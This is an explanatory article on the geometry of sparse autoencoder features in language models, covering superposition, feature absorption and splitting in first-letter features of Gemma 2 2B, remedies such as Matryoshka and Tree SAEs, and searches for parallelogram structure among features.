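# Subspaces and geometric structure among sparse autoencoder features

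## Sparse autoencoders and the arrangement of their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Its purpose is to split that activity into parts, called features, that can be interpreted separately. Each feature responds to only a small share of inputs and has one fixed direction in the space of the model's activity. Many features match something a person can name, such as text in French or the word "January".

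Researchers began using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to list what a model represents, but the directions of the features also have a geometric structure. Features for related things often point in similar directions, some groups share a plane or lie along a curve, and a few are arranged in a meaningful order. It is unclear whether this structure reflects how the model computes, reflects which words occur together in its training text, or is a side effect of training the autoencoder. Circuit analysis, which traces cause and effect inside the model, offers a way to test hypotheses based on the geometry.

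### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. This list is a vector, meaning a point in 2,304-dimensional space or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point. The vectors a model computes while processing text are called its activations.

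Each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers contains an attention part, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

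They observe that layers can send different information to different places by writing it into different subspaces of the residual stream, and that a single attention head (one of the parallel units inside the attention part) often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. They also observe that no single coordinate of the stream has special status, because if we rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, the model behaves exactly as before. A single coordinate therefore has no particular reason to mean anything, and anyone who wants to interpret the stream must first find the directions that do.

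### Concepts as directions

The hope that there are such directions to find goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give it in this form:

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + …

Here h(x) is the activation for the input x, each w is the direction of one concept, and each a(x) is a number that measures how strongly that concept is present. A concept is a property or variable that the model itself represents, such as the language of a text. A feature is a unit of the autoencoder. It need not match a concept, and the autoencoder may use many features to represent one concept. Many papers use one word for both concepts and features, and others call the unit a "latent".

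The best-known early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has good support, but some models are counterexamples to the strong one. Early versions of the hypothesis also limited each concept to one dimension, a restriction researchers have since dropped.

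A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly has use for many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores the extra concepts in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. These overlaps cause interference, because a concept that is present also produces a weak signal for every concept whose direction overlaps with its own.

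Shi and colleagues give an example with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each concept is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input. The scheme works well as long as the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

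Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small ReLU networks to compress five made-up concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

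### The autoencoder

In a real model nobody knows the concepts beforehand, so one has to estimate their directions from activations alone. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, did this for the Gemma 2 models with more than 400 SAEs. An SAE takes an activation x and produces one number per feature, with far more features than x has entries: in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the 2B model, between 16,384 and about a million. If E and D stand for the encoder and decoder matrices, the computation is:

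f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

The function σ is a ReLU or a close relative, so no feature's activation is ever negative. Each column d of the matrix D is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector which that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b and c to lower a loss with two terms:

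loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and S(f) is a penalty that grows with feature activity. The constant λ sets their relative weight.

The main variants differ in how they keep f sparse:

- **L1** SAEs penalise the sum of the activations. One would rather penalise L0, the number of active features, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow.
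- **TopK** SAEs keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, give each feature its own threshold, zero everything below it, and penalise L0 itself with the help of approximate gradients.
- **Crosscoders**, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, change the scope instead. One set of features reads from several layers, and each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer.

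Training could lower the L1 penalty without gaining sparsity by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that holding each decoder direction to length one prevents this. This explains the convention of using unit-length directions in the geometry literature. Gemma Scope's training applies the same constraint, so only the angles between its decoder directions carry information.

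A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the error can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The part of the activations that the autoencoder misses will contain some of whatever structure the model has.

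### Measuring an arrangement

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two vectors are in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The cosine between two decoder directions is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Suppose one unit vector in 2,304 dimensions is fixed, another is random, and the axes are rotated so that the fixed vector lies along the first. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/2,304, so the typical size of a cosine is the square root of that, 1/48, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 between two decoder directions is therefore about 14 standard deviations from the mean of zero. It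 would stand out even in a search through every pair in a dictionary of 16,384 features, because the largest cosine among that many random pairs, about 134 million, would be only about 0.12.

Packing many directions into a space need not make them overlap more, on average, than random directions would. Shi and colleagues review a classical lower bound on this overlap. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors sum to at least d(d − m)/m. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this gives a minimum root-mean-square cosine of 0.019. Adding more directions never raises that minimum above 1/48, which is about the value for random directions.

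The comparison with random vectors assumes that they can point anywhere in the space, but real activations may not use all of it. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that token embeddings, the vectors a model starts from, mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions. If a dictionary's directions effectively filled only 100 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions would be 0.1, and hundreds of thousands of those 134 million pairs would exceed 0.3 by chance. So a high cosine rules out random placement in the full space, but the two features may still be unrelated in meaning.

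For groups of more than two features, we can look at the span of their decoder directions, which is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of those directions. The span of one direction is a line, and the span of two is a plane unless they are parallel. A flat set like these that passes through the origin is called a subspace. Seven decoder directions could span seven dimensions or all lie close to one plane. Because feature activations cannot be negative, a group that spans a plane may still cover only a wedge of it, and other features are then needed to reach the far side.

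Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for finding such subspaces in data. It centres a cloud of points and finds the direction along which they vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the previous ones. It also gives each component's share of the total variance. Researchers run PCA on activations or decoder directions and plot the leading components, hoping to see a circle or a line. PCA cannot replace an SAE, because it never returns more directions than the space has dimensions. It also returns a best-fitting plane for any data, so an apparent shape in a plot needs support from the variance shares and from a comparison with random or shuffled points.

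### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is the set of components or features that produces a given behaviour, together with the causal links between them. A circuit for choosing "are" over "is" would run from the components or features that detect a plural subject to those that raise the probability of "are". Unlike a plot of feature directions, a proposed circuit implies predictions about what happens when a part is removed.

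An attribution graph is a tentative description of the circuit a model uses on one prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges estimate how much each feature drives another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviates correctly. They traced separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials. Because the graph describes a replacement model built from features, they tested its paths by perturbing the original model. The graph also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one position to another.

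Three interventions do most of the causal testing in this field.

**Ablation** removes part of an activation, for instance by setting one feature, or the activation's component in a subspace, to zero or to its average. If the model still shows the behaviour being tested, either it did not depend on that part for the behaviour or another part can replace it.

**Patching** copies a value from a model's run on one input into its run on another. If copying only the part of an activation that lies in a certain plane changes the answer from "Monday" to "Tuesday", then that plane carries the information about the day.

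**Steering** means moving an activation in a chosen direction to see how the output changes. A large move can produce an activation that never occurs on ordinary text, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the first, some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. At the third, researchers have identified the feature's direction. At the fifth, an intervention changes behaviour along the claimed pathway, and at the sixth, the account predicts cases it was not fitted to. Geometry alone reaches the third level at best, and may not reach even that, because good scores on common evaluations are weak evidence that an SAE's directions are right. In a 2026 experiment that the survey cites, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points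 scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

### Does superposition explain the order?

In its simplest form, superposition gives a reason for feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, but not for any further structure. Overlap between directions causes interference, so a good arrangement keeps overlap low, and it doesn't matter which concepts end up next to each other.

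The features in trained dictionaries have geometric structure. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones that stay close together, and the directions for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. In 2024, Mendel, of Apollo Research, argued that the superposition hypothesis cannot explain this kind of structure.

Under the argument's test, understanding a space of activations means being able to describe it, in terms one understands, well enough for someone else to build a working copy. The test is applied to an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a perfect description of each feature, both of which current SAEs lack. A colleague is told what all the features stand for and when they fire, then places their directions at random, nearly perpendicular to each other. If superposition fully explained the space, this copy would be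 as good as the original. But in the copy, the feature for Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, or to a feature for legal boilerplate, and the model can do less with it. Sending the decoder matrix as well would repair the copy without explaining it, since nobody can say what the numbers in that matrix contain.

Mendel also offered a reason why SAEs might succeed even if single directions are the wrong units. In a space where the distance between two sentences always equals their difference in meaning, sentences about blue things would cluster, and so would sentences about boats. A method that looks for clusters would find both. The clusters would be real, but they would result from the layout of the space rather than being its basic units.

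The claim that the model can do less with the scrambled copy is the step that needs the most support. A plot can easily show that the order exists, but whether later layers use it is a causal question, and Mendel conceded that a powerful enough method will find structure in activations that the model cannot use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which cites Mendel, suggests that treating activations as a bag of features may be workable if only the relations between neighbouring features matter, but that current methods may have a fundamental problem if the position of every feature relative to all the others matters.

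The main reply is that concepts in real text are correlated. Mendel had briefly allowed for this by letting the description include the correlations between features. Scherlis, who reviewed the argument and mostly agreed with it, objected that this concedes too much, because a full table of correlations nearly determines the directions and contains everything interesting about them.

Earlier work on superposition had already addressed correlation. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks concepts that always occur together, the networks stored them at right angles if there was room. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, and with less still, merged them into a single direction, their principal component. Concepts that never occur together ended up opposite each other. Superposition can therefore explain why related concepts sometimes sit close together, at least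 when space is short.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) take this much further in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Overlap between concepts that tend to occur together can help, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. Small networks trained on word occurrences in real text developed clusters by topic and a ring of months in calendar order. These results are a strong argument against the claim that such order lies outside superposition altogether, but they don't explain every case. Networks that learn to add numbers modulo some fixed number also arrange them on circles, even though no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues attribute those circles to the sines and cosines that the network has to represent to do the sum. They propose distinguishing the two kinds of arrangement by checking whether an arrangement matches how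 often its members occur together, but leave doing this in a full language model to future work.

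## First-letter features: splitting and absorption

Prieto and colleagues' networks show that training a model can place related concepts close together. Training an autoencoder can also place its features for related concepts close together, even when the model represents those concepts at right angles. The best-studied examples involve hierarchies, in which one concept, the child, occurs only when a more general one, the parent, also occurs. For example, "labrador" is a child of "dog", and the word "short" is a child of "starts with S".

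In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature from a smaller dictionary. For example, features for algebra and geometry may replace a feature for mathematics. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to fire on some of its examples, because a more specific feature fires on them instead and includes the general feature's direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named and explained absorption by studying features for the first letters of words. It is easy to check a word's first letter, and so to count how often such a feature fails to fire when it should.

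### Why one feature is cheaper than two

Chanin and colleagues first used synthetic data, so they knew which concepts an SAE should recover. They gave four concepts perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when present. The first concept was present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty on 100 million samples. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, one per feature.

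They then let the second concept (the child) occur only in samples that contained the first (the parent), still in 5% of all samples. The parent feature kept the correct decoder direction but now fired only when the child concept was absent. The child feature fired at the right times, but its decoder direction now combined both concepts' directions. The features for the two remaining concepts were as accurate as before.

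The L1 penalty explains this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for whatever else distinguishes the word "short", and suppose they are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation for "short" is then s + w. If each direction has its own feature, both fire with strength 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. A single feature along (s + w)/√2 can reconstruct the same vector by firing with strength √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the single feature gives the lower loss. In a TopK SAE, using one active feature instead of two leaves room for another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

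The loss also falls all the way from the correct solution to the absorbed one, so gradient descent meets no barrier between them. Chanin and colleagues proved this for an SAE whose child direction can grow longer, where the loss drops from 2 to 1. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the loss for directions of fixed length. If the child feature takes over a fraction α of the parent's component, the parent feature fires at 1 − α and the child feature at √(1 + α²). These activations sum to 2 when α is 0, 1.62 when α is one half, and 1.41 when α is 1.

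Absorption changes the child's decoder direction, which now has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's, although the two concepts are perpendicular in the data. This closeness comes entirely from the sparsity penalty, so anyone who looked only at the dictionary would wrongly conclude that the model stores "short" close to "starts with S". The parent's decoder direction looks normal, but its encoder gains a negative component along w that keeps the feature at zero on "short". Chanin and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch between encoder and decoder could help detect absorption, though it may have other causes.

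Absorption can also be partial. When the parent concept varied in strength, the parent feature still fired alongside the child feature, but only at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, and not at all when the parent concept's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent feature fired at 0.67 on samples with both concepts, compared with 1.00 on samples with the parent alone.

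### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of one more word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at that last word. Each probe is a classifier that uses the single direction in the activations that best separates words starting with its letter from all others. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

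In a layer 3 dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 59, the feature for S was number 6510, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a feature's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the right words on which it fires), and its maximum is 1. Feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires there instead. A reader would not guess from its strongest examples that it is related to spelling.

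The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth that of feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on the words that activate it, so it adds about the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

Chanin and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the model uses that component. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the S component from feature 1085's direction and ablated only the remainder, the effect disappeared. A cosine of 0.12 means the S component makes up 1.4% of the direction's squared length, yet it accounted for essentially all of the feature's effect on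 the answer.

This trace is much fainter than the 0.71 of the toy model because the word's own component is much larger than the letter's. If we treat the probe's direction as the letter's, a feature with a cosine of 0.12 must fire at 8.33 to supply one unit of the letter. The rest of its contribution then has length 8.27. Two separate features would have a total activation of 9.27, so absorption reduces the total by 0.94, nearly all of the letter feature's activation. When the components are equal, the reduction is 0.59. Absorption therefore reduces total activation the most, and leaves the faintest trace, when the components are most unequal.

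Such a trace is hard to find without knowing the parent's direction in advance. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest cosine with one fixed probe would be about 0.08, so a cosine of 0.12 stands out. But among all pairs of features, a few cosines would be near 0.12 by chance.

### Counting the misses

In a dictionary at layer 0, features 7112 and 7657 fire on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". This is ordinary splitting, and Chanin and colleagues wanted to keep it apart from absorption. They used k-sparse probes, classifiers that may look at only k features. Going from one feature to two raised the F1 score for L by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, a second feature made almost no difference. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Splits like this do little harm, since both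 halves are easy to find and to describe. (Splitting can also occur because a concept needs several dimensions.)

They measured absorption on the words that remained. For each letter, they collected the tokens the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's split features fired. On each of these tokens, they estimated the effect of ablating each active feature. They counted the token as absorption if the feature with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number of all tokens the probe classified correctly.

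The cosine condition is weak, because about one random direction in nine would pass it, and Chanin and colleagues describe it as a filter that takes little compute. The measure relies mainly on the ablation, which makes it conservative. It misses cases where two features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter from the word to the position where the model answers.

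They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in dictionaries with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and also higher at low L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. Jin and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 19% in BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of the same model, with 65,536 features and about 100 active per token.

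Raising L0 reduces absorption but also lowers precision. The letter features had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. No dictionary matched the linear probes at any setting. Absorption also matters for circuit analysis, because a spelling circuit would need feature 1085 as a node for "short" and other word features for other words.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. This often worked in the best dictionaries, but the edit changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce that pattern, although they did not test whether it was the cause.

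### Would a larger dictionary settle it?

Splitting would end if a large enough dictionary reached a final list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested two requirements for such a list. It must be complete, and its features must be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into simpler ones.

They tested completeness by stitching, which inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Reconstruction improves if an inserted feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and gets worse if the feature repeats something already there, because the stitched SAE then adds the same component twice. They applied this to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two from Gemma Scope. The largest cosine between the inserted feature and any feature of the smaller SAE predicted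 the outcome fairly well. In GPT-2, features whose largest cosine was below about 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to it. On text where this feature fires, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So the smaller dictionary is missing information, and its features are not just coarser versions of the larger one's. Leask and colleagues found such new features at each of the four increases in dictionary size they examined, from 768 features to 12,288.

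Other features in the larger dictionaries each closely matched several features of the smaller one, which ordinary splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues illustrate what may be happening with coloured shapes. A small dictionary could describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire on each input. A dictionary with nine features could have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one would fire. As in absorption, a feature along the sum of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each. But here neither concept implies the other, so sparsity can lead a large enough dictionary to merge concepts that form no hierarchy.

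To see whether they could break such features down, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-features, of which about four were active for each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" decomposed into meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. The direction for "rugby" included a meta-feature for words starting with R. Absorption would leave letter components like these in features for particular words.

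Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. These results are good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are not atomic, but weaker evidence that the meta-features are atomic, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions and has its own sparsity constraint.

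### Why hierarchies are unstable

The toy model shows that absorption lowers the loss in one simple case. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. The derivation assumes an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length one, and an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for every input.

For two features, g is the second feature's activation divided by its average over the data, minus 1, so g equals −1 whenever the second feature is off. The angle between the two decoder directions is θ. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of g on inputs where the first feature is off. If the features are independent and sparse, g ranges from −1 to well above 1 on those inputs, so any angle is allowed.

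Suppose instead that the first feature is for dogs and the second for labradors. Whenever the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is off too, so g is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ to be 1, which would make the two directions identical. A dictionary with separate features for a parent and its child is therefore never optimal, whatever the angle between them.

Splitting removes the conflict by replacing the dog feature with one feature per breed, so that no two fire together. On this account, absorption is a form of splitting that keeps a general feature, which fires only for dogs whose breed has no feature of its own.

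Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations on its training data. Violations did appear when the same SAE processed French and German Wikipedia or computer code. The test is lenient because a pair passes at any angle up to 90 degrees if the child fires at its average strength or more without the parent on even one input. So the result rules out strict hierarchies among those features but not loose ones.

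The theory also predicts that features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. If two features fire on an input, one new feature that points straight at that input can replace them with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited features, the best dictionary has one for every distinct direction in the data, except for inputs so close to the SAE's offset that they need none. This fits what Leask and colleagues found, and it means the number of features in a family depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

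Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when it pays to drop the children instead. They give each child in a family the direction v + αr, where v is a unit vector that the whole family shares and r is a unit vector specific to that child. All these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active feature. If k children are present together, there are two simple options:

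- One feature per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs λk.
- A single feature along v misses all the child-specific parts, for an error of α²k, and costs λ. The total is α²k + λ.

The shared feature gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). This threshold falls as more children are present at once. With α = 0.5, it is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five.

Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. Here the parent direction displaces the children, whereas in the first-letter case a child displaces the parent. The two results are compatible because a token is only one word, so k is 1. The shared feature is then never the better choice, since it saves no active features and adds error.

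TopK SAEs trained on data built to the formula's assumptions switched from child features to a shared one about where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues had fixed a test in advance that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed a new measure of how much better the dictionary matches a family's shared direction than its members' directions. On new families, this measure had correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 with the predicted threshold at two layers. But they held family size fixed, so the estimated threshold depended only on α². The correlations therefore show only that the shared direction matches better in families whose members differ little, which one might expect without the formula.

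### Remedies and their costs

If the ordinary objective rules out parent–child pairs, fixing this requires changing the objective or the architecture. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first few thousand features must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must each larger set that contains them, up to the full dictionary. A general feature in the first group still has to fire on "short" even if a later group has a specific feature for it, because the first group must reconstruct the input without that later feature.

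Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a penalty without changing the architecture. For each feature, it finds the other feature with the most similar decoder direction. It then adds the L2 norms of the two features' activations over a batch of inputs and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between their decoder directions.

The toy model's frequencies show why this works against absorption. In 100 samples, the parent concept occurs alone in 20 and with the child in 5. Compared with separate features, absorption lowers the total L1 penalty from 30 to 27.1 but raises the sum of the two square roots from √25 + √5 = 7.24 to √20 + √10 = 7.63. The cosine factor increases this difference, because it is 0 for the separate features and one half for the absorbed pair.

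Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each five times with 65,536 features, about 100 of them active per token. They included OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises high cosines between decoder directions. In the results below, the fidelity score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged and 0 if it harms them as much as deleting the activations would.

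| SAE | Absorption rate | Average cosine with nearest feature | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

In Jin and colleagues' results, the Matryoshka SAE has about half the absorption rate of C²R, although they describe C²R as the best of these methods on absorption. Their case for C²R rests on fidelity, where the Matryoshka SAE does slightly worse. Its reconstructions disturb the model's predictions about 6% more than BatchTopK's, which seems a small loss for someone who needs reliable general features. C²R's lead over OrtSAE is within the variation between training runs, so most of its benefit may come from pushing directions apart. The methods barely differed on splitting. C²R adds slightly more training time than OrtSAE, which adds under 10%.

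Another drawback of C²R is that it penalises similar directions whatever the reason for their similarity. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features that are legitimately aligned. Low cosine similarity between features in a C²R dictionary is therefore weak evidence of how the model arranges its concepts.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Training assigns features to parents in higher layers of a tree, and a child can fire only when its parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the higher layers must also reconstruct the input without the lower ones. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than either. Their main drawback is dead features, which never fire because their parents rarely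 do. Periodically moving these features to parents that fire more often helps, but Cao and colleagues still report more dead features than in other SAEs.

Cao and colleagues also show that firing patterns alone don't reliably indicate hierarchy. One of their features fires on times such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active whenever an unrelated feature fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". They therefore also train a probe for the child feature's concept and require both features' decoder directions to be among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe. Many more pairs passed in tree SAEs than in the other SAEs, though some pairs in the tree still failed.

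When a parent feature fires every time its child does, their decoder directions are almost perpendicular. Cao and colleagues measured an absolute cosine of 0.044 for such pairs in a Tree SAE, while random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average 0.029. The parent already supplies the shared component, so the child only has to add what is specific to it. A hierarchy that works as intended is therefore nearly invisible in a plot of decoder directions, whereas features in an absorbed hierarchy can have visibly similar directions.

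## Parallelograms and co-firing groups in a Gemma 2 dictionary

Chanin and colleagues knew which letters to look for, but one can also search a whole dictionary for structure without choosing a concept first. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this at three scales, treating the decoder directions in Gemma Scope dictionaries as clouds of points. They looked for sets of four features that form parallelograms, for large groups of features that fire in the same documents and lie close together, and for an overall shape of the cloud.

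### Parallelograms among features

In the "king" and "queen" example from word vectors, the four words form a parallelogram if the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". For four vectors a, b, c and d, the two shapes of interest are:

parallelogram: b − a ≈ d − c

trapezoid: b − a ≈ t(d − c), for some positive number t

In a trapezoid, the two steps must be parallel but can differ in length. The steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern would be the parallel sides of a trapezoid if both pointed in a "capital of" direction.

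Li and colleagues searched for such shapes without a list of relations by computing pairwise differences between vectors and clustering them with K-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each difference to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. If there is a "capital of" direction, the differences for all country–capital pairs should end up in one cluster. This is a search for parallelograms, or for trapezoids if every difference is scaled to length one before clustering.

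The first search for parallelograms among SAE features found mostly noise. The test is demanding because decoder directions have length one, so the fourth corner, b + c − a, must also have length one. That requires cos(a, b) + cos(a, c) − cos(b, c) = 1, which is impossible if the features are nearly perpendicular.

Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes would pass this test. Their four features are "blue square", "blue triangle", "red square" and "red triangle". Pairs that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5, and pairs that share neither have a cosine of 0, so the four features form an exact parallelogram. A dictionary with separate features for blue, red, square and triangle could describe the same activations without containing a parallelogram. A parallelogram among features therefore suggests that the SAE has merged concepts, and the absence of one is only weak evidence about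 the model.

K-means can also group differences just because they start from the same feature. Two such differences have a cosine of 0.5 even when all the features involved are perpendicular, which could easily hide a weaker relation between pairs of features.

### Removing word length

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues examined the model's own activations in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, where many features correspond to a single token. They used word pairs from an existing dataset of relations. Even in these activations, sets of four words that should have formed parallelograms or trapezoids were far from doing so.

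Word length was the main cause of the distortion. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which moved its corner of the parallelogram out of place. At layer 0, the leading principal component of the differences mostly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. Li and colleagues call such directions distractors and could not interpret all of them.

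They removed distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which needs to know which relation each pair of words belongs to. It looks for directions w that maximise the ratio

(wᵀBw) / (wᵀWw)

where B is the covariance of the relations' average differences and W is the covariance of individual differences around the average for their relation. Word length varies widely among country–capital pairs, so its direction has a large denominator and LDA discards it. A "capital of" direction has a small denominator, because all those pairs share it. After the projection, the clusters were much tighter and the countries and capitals came close to forming a trapezoid.

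This repair worked on model activations, not SAE features, and it used labels, which an unlabelled dictionary lacks. LDA also directly optimises the tightness shown in the plots. If there are fewer labelled pairs than the 2,304 dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate almost any labelling, even a random one. A convincing test would therefore use pairs held out from the fit.

The abstract nevertheless presents parallelograms and trapezoids as a finding about SAE features. The conclusion of *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), the version in the journal *Entropy*, says only that they "may be revealed" once distractors are removed. The results support approximate relation directions in the model's activations but leave open whether such directions also exist among its SAE features.

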